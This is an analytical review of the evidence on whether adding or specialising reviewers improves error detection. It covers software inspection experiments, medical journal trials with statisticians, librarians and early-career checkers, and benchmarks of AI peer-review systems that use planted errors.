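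The researchers had simulated the experiment and concluded that as few as five inspections of each type could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in detection rate. But the published simulations assumed roughly 16 to 32 defects in each unit. Either the real units contained fewer defects, which would have made the experiment less sensitive than planned, or the reviewers missed more than three quarters of them.

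A later analysis of the same inspections, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), supports the view that other differences obscured the effect of team size. In its statistical model of the number of defects found, about half of the variation was associated with the size of the code unit, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two particular reviewers was present. The number of reviewers and sessions explained much less. Porter and colleagues chose these factors from many candidates, so the model may exaggerate how much those two reviewers mattered. Even so, a manager at Lucent would probably have gained more from learning who reviewed well than from adding another reviewer at random.

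The N-fold and Lucent results conflict less than they seem to. In the N-fold experiments, every team read the same document, and the researchers merged the lists of planted errors the teams found. Adding a team could not lower the total, so the useful result is how much each one raised it. At Lucent, one form of inspection could easily be assigned code with more defects than another, and nobody knew how many defects any unit contained. Under the N-fold model, a second team would have raised the number of defects found by about 40 percent, from three or four per unit to about five. The Lucent experiment could have missed an increase of that size.

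The two sets of results are good evidence for adding a second reviewer and weaker evidence for adding a fourth. Even a ninth team adds one percentage point, which may be worth paying for when a missed error could do serious harm, but a manager should first ask whether a different method would add more.

### Pooling AI reviewers

An AI model can reread a paper for a few cents, which makes it easy to confuse several readings with several reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) compared the two by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including statistical mistakes and unsupported claims about causes. The models found the errors too easily in the first version, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting information that readers would need, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its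 main measure.

Between March and June 2026, Litvak ran the papers through versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and through two commercial review services. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the commercial services raised the total to 93. The other systems found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. Newer models would probably score differently, and Litvak treats the pattern as more important than the ranking.

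Running the same model with the same instructions on the same papers three times uncovered no additional errors. The formula would predict a large gain if each reading had an independent chance of catching each error. But a given model seems to have been almost certain either to catch a particular error or to miss it, so its three readings were closer to one review than to three. Litvak did not vary the settings that control how random a model's output is, and more varied readings might find more errors.

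Different models helped because they had different weaknesses, as with the students who used different inspection methods. Refine.ink, one of the commercial services, added more to the best model's list than any other system did, but an organisation choosing a second reviewer by overall score would have passed it over, because it caught only 57 errors by itself. It did well on study design, statistics and internal consistency, and poorly on causal claims and on whether the findings would generalise. It cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model.

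The systems were still far from independent. Eleven independent reviewers with the same individual scores would all miss a particular error only about once in 6,500 times, so together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. Instead, all eleven systems missed the same seven errors. Some correlation was inevitable, because the eleven included the same models with different reasoning settings, and some errors were surely harder to catch than others.

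AI systems can share many more mistakes than this, as the three language models did when they repeated most of another model's grading errors. This may be partly because they were tested on cases that a model had already failed, but the task probably matters too. Judges choosing between a few grades have few ways to be wrong, whereas reviewers looking for problems in a long paper can each miss a different one. Results about pooling reviewers therefore may not apply to pooling verdicts.

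All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the authors' preregistration, a public record of a study's plan made in advance, and their statement that they had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did. Litvak cites a separate test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document. Repeating the review doesn't help with such errors, because if every reviewer's chance of noticing an omission is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of reviewers.

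In the benchmark, a language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. Litvak also did not verify every planted error by hand, and nobody knows how closely the mixture of planted errors resembles the mistakes in real psychology papers. A University of Chicago group used the same approach in eight other subject areas, and Litvak reports that the group's best system recovered 71.6 percent of the planted errors. The similar figure is reassuring about the detection rate of a single system, but it doesn't measure how much pooling adds.

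Litvak did not measure false alarms either, and the number of them could determine whether pooling is worthwhile. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. All eleven systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Many of these comments may be correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but someone has to check them.

Human reviewers create the same burden. At Lucent, only 13 percent of the issues that reviewers noted while reading on their own turned out to be true defects. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. Since false alarms seldom overlap, their number grows almost in proportion to the number of reviewers, while each added reviewer finds fewer new errors. The last reviewer's list can therefore take nearly as long to check as the first one's but contain very few real errors that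 the others missed.

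## Giving each reviewer a different kind of error to look for

Reviewers with the same instructions tend to miss the same errors, so each extra reviewer contributes less. Giving them different errors to look for might spread their attention more widely. Parnas and Weiss (1985) described an early way of doing this in *Active Design Reviews*. They developed it at the US Naval Research Laboratory during a project to rewrite the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft.

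In the usual design review, they wrote, the designers sent out a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead, and the reviewers, many of them administrators with no training in software, read as much as they could. The designers then presented the design at a large meeting for discussion. Everyone was responsible for the whole design, so it could easily happen that nobody examined any part closely. Specialists in one aspect of the system had to judge all of it. Reviewers who felt intimidated, or had only a vague idea of their task, could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

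Parnas and Weiss replaced the large meeting with several small reviews, each with its own purpose and its own kind of reviewer. They used four for the part of the software that handled the devices connected to the aircraft's computer. In the first, an expert on a device, who did not have to be a programmer, checked whether the designers' assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced it with another model. In the second, a programmer with experience of similar devices checked whether the stated assumptions covered everything that other programs would need. In the third, a programmer with the same kind of experience checked whether the functions provided were sufficient. In the fourth, a programmer who knew aircraft software in general checked that the assumptions and the functions were consistent. Parnas and Weiss thought it might help if this programmer knew little about the device, presumably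 because someone who knows it well can fill a gap in the document without noticing. Every section of the design went through all four reviews, but one person rarely did more than one kind.

The designers also wrote questions that a reviewer could answer only by using the document, such as "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" A reviewer could have said yes without looking if asked only whether such assumptions existed. To name them, the reviewer has to find them, and if they aren't there, the reviewer has discovered an omission.

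For instance, one function reported whether the flight system was in a particular mode. The designers had separately listed the assumption that mode changes could be treated as instantaneous. If they had left it out, a reviewer comparing the function with the list of assumptions should have asked what the function would report halfway through a change. Such questions work because the designers have recorded the same decisions twice, in different forms, so a reviewer can find a gap in one version by comparing it with the other.

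Parnas and Weiss reported finding many more errors this way than in a conventional review, but they gave no counts. They had also changed the documents, the choice of reviewers, the questions and the meetings at the same time.

### No guidance, a checklist and a scenario

In the 1990s, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested the idea on 48 computer science graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent and compared the two groups in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (1998). The reviewers checked software requirements, which are written before the code and state what a system must do. All of them received a list of fault types with definitions, but their other instructions differed.

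Suppose the requirements for a car's cruise control contradict each other, so that the same sequence of events could put the system into either of two modes. Each of the three sets of instructions would lead a reviewer towards this fault in a different way.

- **No guidance.** The reviewer knows from the list of fault types that ambiguous information counts as a fault, but has to work out how to look for it.
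- **A shared checklist.** Every reviewer gets the same page of questions, modelled on those that large companies use. One question asks whether the document specifies all changes of mode unambiguously.
- **A scenario.** This is a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. The reviewer takes each mode in turn, identifies the events that the system monitors in that mode, and looks for a sequence of events that would allow it to enter two or more other modes.

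Each of a team's three members used a different scenario. The scenario for missing or ambiguous functions included searches for conflicting changes of mode and for a sequence of events that would produce no output. The second search gave the reviewer an active way to find omissions. The scenario for incorrect functions included a search for any mode that the system could enter but never leave. In the scenario for inconsistent data, the reviewer recorded the type, units, permitted values and initial value of each item of data, then checked every requirement that used it.

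### What the scenario teams found

The students and professionals worked in teams of three. Each team inspected two documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages) and one for a cruise control (31 pages). Both were written mostly in a formal notation based on tables. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second. They had planted none of these faults, which all came from the original documents or from adapting those documents for the experiment. Reviewers had two hours to read each document alone before their team met to compile a list of faults, and the meetings added nothing on balance.

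Teams that used scenarios for the first document also had to use them for the second, because the researchers feared that people who had learned the procedures would keep using them even when told to read without guidance.

The table shows the average share of the known faults that a team reported.

| Reviewers and document | No guidance | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
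| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Across both documents, the students' scenario teams found 51 percent of the faults, while all the other student teams found 35 percent. For the professionals, the figures were 38 and 21 percent. The checklist, the industry's standard method, did no better than no guidance among the students and significantly worse among the professionals.

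The professional results come from only 12 inspections. Three teams carried out the four inspections that used scenarios, and their detection rates ranged from 27 to 55 percent, so the agreement with the much larger student experiment is more persuasive than the professional figures alone. The professionals also scored lower than the students in every comparison, perhaps because the students, who were taking a course in formal methods, were more comfortable with the notation.

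The scenario teams differed from the others in two ways. Their members had a definite procedure to follow, and each had a different assignment. The experiment included no teams in which all three members followed the same scenario, so it can't show whether the procedures or the division of labour produced the gain.

### Faults outside every assignment

After the experiment, the researchers applied the scenarios themselves to see how many of the known faults a careful reader could find with them. They estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. The scenario teams could easily have missed the rest, since no one was assigned to look for them.

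Regnell, Runeson and Thelin reviewed nine earlier experiments on guided reading in *Are the perspectives really different?* (2000). They report that the students with scenarios found more of the faults their scenarios targeted than students without scenarios did, and about as many of the other faults. As a rough calculation, if a team with scenarios found 35 percent of the faults outside its assignments, as the teams without scenarios did, it would have needed to find about 67 percent of the targeted half to reach 51 percent overall.

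The reviewers probably kept finding faults outside their assignments because they had the whole document and had to read most of it to follow their procedures. They would find fewer if they received only the relevant pages or had no way to report such faults. Even in the experiment, reviewers looked no harder than usual for faults outside their assignments, and the teams probably missed most of them.

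Writing more scenarios would cover more faults, but reviewers have to carry out each one. Parnas and Weiss asked a few people for an overall review, in case the designers had failed to ask about something important. An organisation can also repeat Porter and Votta's check by applying its assignments to old documents with known faults and listing the faults that no assignment would find.

That check can't reveal a kind of fault that nobody has ever found. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) argue in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* that because people usually write checklists from records of past defects, reviewers may overlook whole classes of defect that have not come up before. Scenarios based on the same records have the same weakness, which is a good reason to give at least one reviewer a general assignment.

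### Repeating the scenario experiment

Other researchers had mixed results when they repeated the experiment with the original documents. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no advantage for scenarios among 30 students in Bari, Italy, even on the faults that the scenarios targeted. Scenarios also had no advantage over a checklist in an experiment with 24 students in Linköping, Sweden. With 50 students at Strathclyde, in Scotland, scenarios helped on the cruise-control document but not on the water-level one.

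Regnell and colleagues describe an analysis by Hayes that combined these three experiments with the two American ones. The size of the effect varied too much across experiments for chance to be a likely explanation. Hayes suggested that the American reviewers knew the notation better, and that cruise control was more common in American cars than European ones. The Strathclyde result counts against the second explanation, because scenarios helped reviewers there with the cruise-control document but not with the other one.

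Unfamiliar notation is a more plausible cause. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, the researchers in two of the unsuccessful experiments said their students lacked experience of the subject and had too many new things to learn at once. A reviewer who still struggles to read the tables may gain little from a procedure that involves tracing events through them. Laitenberger and colleagues add that the five experiments together still favoured scenarios, although the estimate of the benefit was very imprecise.

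### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

Scenarios built around classes of fault require someone to decide in advance which classes matter. Perspective-based reading divides the review by the needs of the people who will use the document. One reviewer reads as a tester and has to write tests from the document, another reads as a designer and has to sketch a design from it, and a third reads as a user and has to draft a manual or describe how someone would operate the system.

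A reviewer following the tester's procedure devises a test for each requirement that would show whether the finished system meets it. The reviewer also asks whether the document contains enough information to write the test, whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result, and whether a programmer could reasonably interpret the requirement differently. This can expose gaps in a requirement. For example, a requirement might say that a car park's gate should open when space is available, but to write a test, the reviewer has to decide what should happen when one space is left and two cars are waiting at different entrances.

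In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili, Green and colleagues tested the method on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers first reviewed documents in their usual way, looking for types of problem that NASA had learned to expect. Two days later, each learned one of the three perspectives and used it on different documents. All the documents contained planted defects. Some described familiar systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, while others came from NASA's work on flight dynamics.

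After an inconclusive pilot study with 12 developers in 1994, the researchers shortened the NASA documents and added training. The table shows the results of the main run in 1995, with 14 developers (13 for the NASA documents). The researchers simulated every possible team of three by combining individual reviewers' lists, so the reviewers never met as teams. Each perspective team had one reader from each perspective.

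| Average detection rate, 1995 | Usual method | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, general documents | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| Team of three, general documents | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| One reviewer, NASA documents | 47.2% | 51.2% |
| Team of three, NASA documents | 79.3% | 85.3% |

The team gains were statistically significant for both kinds of document. But individual reviewers also improved, so the team gains don't show that the perspectives complemented each other. If the reviewers had worked independently, the rise in individual scores would have raised the team score by about 12 percentage points on the general documents and 3 points on the NASA documents, compared with actual gains of 14 and 6 points. The comparison is rough because real reviewers are not independent, but it suggests that most of the gain on the general documents came from better individual reading.

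The perspectives overlapped more on the NASA documents. In one, eight of the 15 planted defects were found by readers from all three perspectives, compared with only five of 29 in the cash-machine document. Some of this overlap is expected when everyone finds more defects.

Practice may also explain part of the improvement, as Basili and colleagues acknowledged, since everyone used the usual method first. They had too few volunteers for a separate control group and wanted every participant to receive the training. But some developers didn't fully adopt the new method, which would have hidden part of its benefit. Experienced reviewers were more likely to go back to their habits, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." Years of experience as a tester, designer or user did not predict how well someone used that perspective. In a later experiment with 66 students at the University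 of Maryland, perspectives helped those with low or medium experience, while the most experienced showed no significant gain.

Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspectives with a checklist for reviewing program code, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. The developers worked in pairs and used both methods during a training course. With the checklist, both members of a pair answered the same 27 questions, such as whether the program declared every variable before using it. With perspectives, one member wrote a description of what each function did and compared it with the specification. The other devised test cases and worked through the code by hand to see whether it would give the right results.

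Pairs with different perspectives found more defects than pairs with checklists and spent less effort per defect, even though they had the extra work of writing descriptions and test cases. In an earlier trial, 11 Bosch developers using different perspectives found sets of defects that overlapped little. But the perspective pairs in the larger study, like the scenario teams, received both a more demanding procedure and separate assignments, so either could explain their better results.

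### Do different perspectives find different errors?

Regnell and colleagues tested the division of labour more directly, by asking whether the perspectives led reviewers to different defects. They assigned 30 students at Lund University in Sweden to three perspectives, ten to each. Half of each group reviewed the cash-machine document from the NASA experiment, and the other half the parking-garage document.

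The three groups found largely the same defects, in similar numbers and at similar speeds. In each document, ten defects were found by at least one reader from every perspective, and only a handful were found from just one perspective. All three groups missed five of the 29 defects in the cash-machine document and six of the 30 in the parking-garage document. The students found an average of 25 percent of the defects, close to the NASA developers' scores on the same documents, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. An earlier experiment in Kaiserslautern, Germany, also found no significant difference between the perspectives in detection rates for five classes of defect.

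The Lund experiment could have missed a modest difference. Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether their statistical test was sensitive enough. The test reliably detected a difference only when a perspective's chance of finding its own kind of defect was more than about 30 percentage points above its chance of finding the others, or 20 points when the chances were low. They concluded that the test could detect relatively small differences, but these are large for reviewers who find a quarter of the defects. The simulation also assumed ten readers per perspective for each document, while the experiment had five.

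A more useful comparison uses the published results for each student to estimate how many defects different teams of three would have found. On the parking-garage document, which had 30 defects, teams with one reader from each perspective would have found an average of 14.3, the same as teams whose readers shared a perspective. On the cash-machine document, which had 29 defects, mixed teams would have averaged 14.9 and single-perspective teams 14.4, though three readers with the designer's perspective would have found 16.6. These averages are uncertain because there were so few students, but they give no sign of a substantial benefit from mixing perspectives.

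In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues reported the least favourable result for perspectives. In December 2001 they gave 59 students at Osaka University the design diagrams for either a seminar management system or a hospital management system. Each set contained 15 planted defects. Individual students found about 70 percent of the defects with either method, but simulated teams of three found more with a checklist.

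The difference in materials explains much of this. Students with a checklist inspected every diagram, while those with a perspective inspected only the diagrams relevant to it. Dividing average time by average time per defect suggests that a checklist reader found about ten defects and a perspective reader about five. The percentages were similar evidently because the researchers calculated each perspective reader's percentage using only the defects in the diagrams that reader had received.

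Seven of the 15 defects were in types of diagram that only one perspective covered, so one person in each perspective team looked for them, compared with three in each checklist team. If each reader has a 70 percent chance of catching a defect, one reader will miss it 30 percent of the time and three independent readers will all miss it about 3 percent of the time. The perspective teams would have been at a disadvantage even if their instructions had been excellent. The experiment mostly compares reading the whole work three times with dividing it into parts, and it provides little evidence about giving reviewers different errors to look for.

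Sabaliauskaite and colleagues compared the teams in more than ten billion arrangements for the hospital system alone, and the checklist teams did better in nearly all of them. All of those arrangements were made from the same 29 students, so their number adds no evidence beyond those students' results.

### What explains the conflict

The experiments are easier to reconcile as evidence for two separate claims. The first is that reviewers find more errors when their instructions require them to do something with the document, such as write a test or trace a sequence of events. The American scenario experiments, the NASA results and the Bosch study support this, although the European repetitions of the scenario experiment show that it can fail when reviewers are still learning the notation. The second is that reviewers with different assignments find different errors. The evidence for this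 is weaker, because most of the successful experiments changed the procedure and the division of labour at the same time, and the Lund experiment, which kept a demanding procedure for everyone, found little benefit from mixing assignments.

The perspectives may have been too similar. A tester, a designer and a user all have to work through the same requirements, and any of them is likely to notice a sentence that makes no sense. Scenarios aimed at particular faults give reviewers more distinct tasks, and the American students did find more of the faults they were told to look for. The Ohio State students who combined a checklist with a simulation tool also found more defects than teams that used a single method, perhaps because running a model of the requirements is very different from reading them.

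Longer instructions are not necessarily better. In an experiment in Trondheim, Norway, 48 students used either the NASA version of perspective-based reading or a version with more detailed directions. Those with the detailed directions took longer, reported fewer possible defects and had no higher detection rate. How well perspective-based reading compares with a checklist also depends on the quality of the checklist. The Osaka researchers wrote 20 questions for design diagrams and told reviewers where to look as well as what to look for, so their checklist was probably harder to outperform than a general list of yes-or-no questions.

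The safer change to a review is to give reviewers tasks that produce something to check, such as a test case or a list of the assumptions behind each function, instead of questions they can answer with a quick yes. Whether each reviewer should have a different task depends on how much the tasks' results overlap. An organisation can measure this on its own work by having several reviewers do each task, all reading the same document separately. If teams with mixed tasks find no more errors than teams of the same size that share the best task, dividing the tasks did not help.

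## Adding a specialist to a general review

In most of those experiments, the reviewers had similar training and differed mainly in their instructions. A specialist has knowledge the other reviewers lack, and so might notice errors that the others would miss whatever their instructions. Several medical journals have tested this in randomised trials that compare the usual reviewers alone with the usual reviewers plus a specialist.

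### Statisticians at *Medicina Clínica*

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly medical journal in Barcelona. The researchers randomised 129 papers that the editors had chosen to send out for review between May 2004 and March 2005. Every paper went to two clinicians, and about half also went to a statistical reviewer. Separately, the clinicians for about half of the papers received a letter suggesting that they use a reporting guideline, which lists what an article should contain. This two-by-two design let the researchers estimate the effects of the statistical reviewer and the letter from the same papers.

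Two evaluators scored each paper before and after review on 36 items, such as the description of the sample and the choice of statistical methods. They gave each item 1 to 5 points, so totals could range from 36 to 180. The average score before review was 84.5. Papers reviewed without a statistician gained between 4 and 5 points, while the two groups with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. The researchers estimated that adding a statistician raised scores by 5.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7), equivalent to one more point on five or six of the 36 items. Suggesting a guideline had no clear effect (0.9 points, interval −0.3 to 2.1).

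The published intervals are probably too narrow. The reported standard deviation of the improvement is 6.4 points, which for groups of 55 and 60 papers implies a standard error of about 1.2. The interval for the statistician's effect extends only 1.2 points either side of the estimate, but a 95 percent interval should extend about twice as far, from roughly 3.2 to 7.8. An analysis that allowed for the evaluators' guesses about which papers a statistician had reviewed gave 5.9 points, with a more plausible interval of 3.4 to 8.5, so the effect is still clearly above zero.

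Fourteen papers dropped out after randomisation because their authors missed the deadline, and the journal rejected another 16. These losses could have exaggerated the gains if a statistician's demands had driven away the authors least able to meet them. The counts in this paper and in a later follow-up, *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations* by Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues, suggest that this did not happen. Nine of the 69 papers reviewed without a statistician dropped out, and five of the 60 reviewed with one. The journal then rejected 11 of the remaining 60 papers without a statistician and five of the remaining 55 with one. The researchers also tried different assumptions about the missing final scores and reached the same conclusions.

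It is harder to tell whether the statistician's expertise mattered. Papers with a statistician had three reviewers and the others had two, so the extra reader alone could explain the gain, as Cobo and colleagues acknowledge. The largest improvements were in statistical methods, clear reporting and study design, which suggests that expertise helped. But organisation and style also improved, as they might have with a third clinician. A trial that gave the comparison group a third clinician could separate the two explanations.

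The scale also measures how well an article reports the research, not how many errors it contains. An author can raise the score by admitting that a sample was too small, without correcting the problem.

Bruce and colleagues combined part of this trial with an earlier trial of 43 manuscripts at the same journal. Across the 105 papers, adding a statistician improved quality by 0.58 standard deviations (interval 0.19 to 0.98). The effect is moderate, but all the evidence comes from one journal and one research group.

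### A statistician with a guideline

The group's next trial, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), combined the two interventions. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomised 92 papers only after the editors had decided not to reject them, which avoided the earlier problem with missing papers. One senior statistician, Erik Cobo, compared each paper with the relevant guideline and wrote an average of 13.5 suggestions. For 51 papers, the journal sent these suggestions to the authors. The other 41 were meant to have only the usual reviews.

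On a five-point scale of overall quality, papers with the extra review improved by 0.55 points on average and the others by 0.27. After adjustment for their starting quality and type of study, the difference was 0.25, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.54. The researchers had hoped for 0.40. Four papers in the comparison group received the extra review by mistake. Counting them with the papers assigned to it raised the difference to 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63), but that comparison no longer follows the random assignment. The evaluators guessed a paper's group correctly 62 percent of the time, so they may have favoured papers they thought had received the extra review.

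The authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers. One likely reason is that many of the statistician's suggestions concerned decisions made before the study began. For instance, the statistician asked how the sample size had been chosen in more than nine in ten papers, and authors who had never calculated one could only say so.

Vilaró and colleagues later counted how often other articles had cited the papers from both trials, because citations don't depend on an evaluator's judgment. Papers reviewed with both a statistician and a guideline had 43 percent more citations per year than those with the usual review, with an interval of 3 to 98 percent. The second trial contributed most to this estimate. Its median paper in each group had three citations, so the higher average came from a minority of well-cited papers. In the first trial, papers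 reviewed by a statistician without a guideline averaged 8.4 citations, the same as papers with the usual review. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and citations measure attention better than correctness.

### Librarians at three BMJ journals

A larger trial, led by health sciences librarian Melissa Rethlefsen, tested a different specialist. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (2025) reports on 400 manuscripts submitted to *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine*. Most were systematic reviews, which try to find every study of a question and combine the results. A poor search can miss relevant studies and bias the conclusion, but clinicians may not know how to judge a search. For half the manuscripts, the journals invited a librarian or information specialist in addition to the usual reviewers.

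The researchers then examined the first revisions, 76 from the librarian group and 90 from the comparison group. The share with adequately reported searches was 4.4 percentage points higher in the librarian group (interval −2.0 to 10.7). The risk that the search had biased the review differed by only 0.5 points, but the interval was wide, from −13.7 to 14.6. Neither difference was statistically significant. The preprint of *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* reports that one reporting item, the dates of the searches, improved by 16 points. The researchers tested several items separately, so this result could easily be due to chance.

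The clearest difference was in rejections. Within four months of the end of the study, the journals had rejected 98 manuscripts from the librarian group and 70 from the other, a difference of 13.8 percentage points with an interval of 3.9 to 23.8. The librarians' main effect may therefore have been to get papers rejected, which a comparison of revised manuscripts measures badly. Suppose four of ten manuscripts have poor searches and a librarian persuades the editor to reject two of them. The share with poor searches then falls from 40 to 25 percent, though nobody has improved a paper. Such selection should have made the librarian group's revisions look better, so it is surprising that they looked much the same as the other group's. The extra rejections may have had little to do with the searches, or the trial may have been too small to show the benefit.

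Adding any reviewer can increase rejections without improving decisions, because it gives the editor another possible reason to reject a paper. If each reviewer independently objects to 20 percent of papers, and the editor rejects a paper whenever anyone objects, the editor will reject 36 percent of papers with two reviewers and 49 percent with three. To find out whether the librarians stopped the right papers, someone would have to assess the searches in the rejected manuscripts as well.

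Inviting a specialist also does not guarantee a review. Rethlefsen, Price and Schroter, in *Librarian and Information Specialist Perceptions of Peer Reviewing Systematic Reviews*, surveyed 88 specialists who had completed a review in the trial. If each reviewed a different manuscript, fewer than half of the roughly 200 manuscripts in the librarian group had a specialist review. The comparison between the groups would then understate the effect of a librarian's review on a manuscript that receives one. By the same arithmetic, a 13.8-point rise in rejections across the whole group would mean a rise of about 31 points among the manuscripts that specialists reviewed. An effect that large is hard to believe, so chance probably contributed to the difference.

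Of the specialists who answered the survey's questions about their influence, two thirds thought they had affected the editor's decision and 59 percent thought they had affected the authors' revisions. Most concentrated on the search and the review's methods, but they also commented on topics such as the research question, the conclusions and plagiarism, so the journals had added a reviewer who was partly a generalist. In a separate survey, *Librarians as methodological peer reviewers for systematic reviews*, librarians who had reviewed systematic reviews overwhelmingly recommended rejection or revision. That fits the trial, though the survey had no ordinary reviewers for comparison.

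The Spanish statisticians improved papers without causing more rejections, while the librarians seem to have increased rejections without improving the papers. The difference may be in how much work the problems take to fix. An author can add a missing confidence interval in an afternoon, but one who searched the wrong databases may have to repeat the search, read the new studies and redo the analysis, so an editor may prefer to reject the paper.

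### Junior reviewers with a narrow task

A reviewer with a narrow remit doesn't have to be an expert. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After online training, each checked one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer. The tool covers eight topics from CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. For each topic, the reviewer records whether specific pieces of information are present. In a ninth check, the reviewer compares the trial's main outcome with the one its authors had publicly registered, in case they had switched to a more favourable result.

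The researchers compared these answers with the existing reports from the journals' own reviewers, who averaged 2.5 per manuscript. Two people experienced in writing systematic reviews decided which topics each manuscript had reported inadequately. In the table, sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of adequately reported topics that the reviewers did not flag.

| | Early-career researchers with COBPeer | Usual review |
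|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Switched main outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
| Switched main outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |

Across all nine checks, the early-career researchers found 352 of 421 real problems, while the usual reviewers found 80. The early-career researchers also raised more false alarms, 241 compared with 131, but 59 percent of their complaints were correct, compared with 38 percent for the usual reviewers.

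The usual reviewers criticized 19 percent of the topics with a real problem and 20 percent of those without one, so their comments were almost useless as a guide to these particular gaps. On average, they classified 5.03 of the nine topics correctly per manuscript, and the early-career researchers classified 6.39. Someone who marked every topic adequate without reading anything would have scored 5.46, since most topics were adequate. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore a better measure of the tool's value than the difference in average scores.

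Some checks worked much better than others. The early-career researchers caught 16 of the 18 manuscripts that gave inadequate details of the trial's registration and raised only five false alarms among the other 101. They also caught 69 of the 71 manuscripts that reported harms inadequately, but they objected to 44 of the 48 that reported them adequately, so an objection on this point would give an editor little help. Some of these false alarms may have been real but minor omissions, because the experts counted only gaps that would seriously hinder a systematic review.

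The comparison also favoured the early-career researchers, who had one task and knew they were taking part in a study. The usual reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and when they didn't comment on the reporting, the investigators counted them as judging it adequate. A reviewer who noticed a gap but didn't mention it because they thought the paper had worse problems would have counted as missing it. As in scenario-based software inspection, the narrow assignment came with a detailed procedure, so the study can't show whether the assignment or the procedure helped.

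COBPeer's procedure probably mattered. It required an answer on every point, whereas *Medicina Clínica* told its clinicians about similar guidelines, never asked whether they had used them, and got no clear benefit. Most of the gaps COBPeer covers are omissions, which even careful reviewers often miss. The *BMJ*'s reviewers had missed most of the errors planted in the papers they were given, so a junior colleague with a good list could be a useful addition to experienced reviewers.

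### Specialist checks in AI review

AI reviewers can also divide their work among specialists. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve AI reviewing systems on them. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The researchers spread each paper's errors over three copies to avoid crowding any one of them, and added none to a fourth copy, which they used to test for false alarms.

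One of the twelve systems was the researchers' own, called SKEPTHICAL. It sends each paper to four modules at the same time.

- For citations, a language model selects up to ten important statements that rest on other papers. The system downloads those papers, and another model compares each statement with its source, using nothing else. A second round adds up to three statements that look suspicious.
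- For mathematics, one model extracts the central equations and plans how to check them. A model from a different company checks the transcription, and algebra software then tests the equations and their units.
- For numbers, two models separately list figures that ought to agree, such as a table's rows and its total. The system keeps the ones that both models list, and ordinary computer code does the arithmetic. Another model looks for inconsistencies that these checks missed.
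- For general problems, two models read the whole paper with a checklist and a third reads it without one.

The table compares SKEPTHICAL with three alternatives. Two are single calls to GPT-5.5, one with all of SKEPTHICAL's instructions in a long prompt and the other with a 471-word prompt that names the four kinds of error. The third is Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that had the long instructions and could also run code and download papers.

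| Detection rate | Citations, astrophysics | Citations, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 57.8% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 28.9% | 42.2% | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 73.3% |

SKEPTHICAL caught far more citation errors than the other systems in astrophysics, but no more than the best of them in machine learning. Its detection rate was similar in the two fields, while the others did much better in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned in training. In one astrophysics paper, the researchers changed a figure quoted from an earlier study from 14.3 to 16.5 percent, which a reviewer would normally have to open the earlier study to notice.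 But if a machine-learning paper credits a famous method to the wrong source, a model familiar with the field can detect the error without looking up the source.

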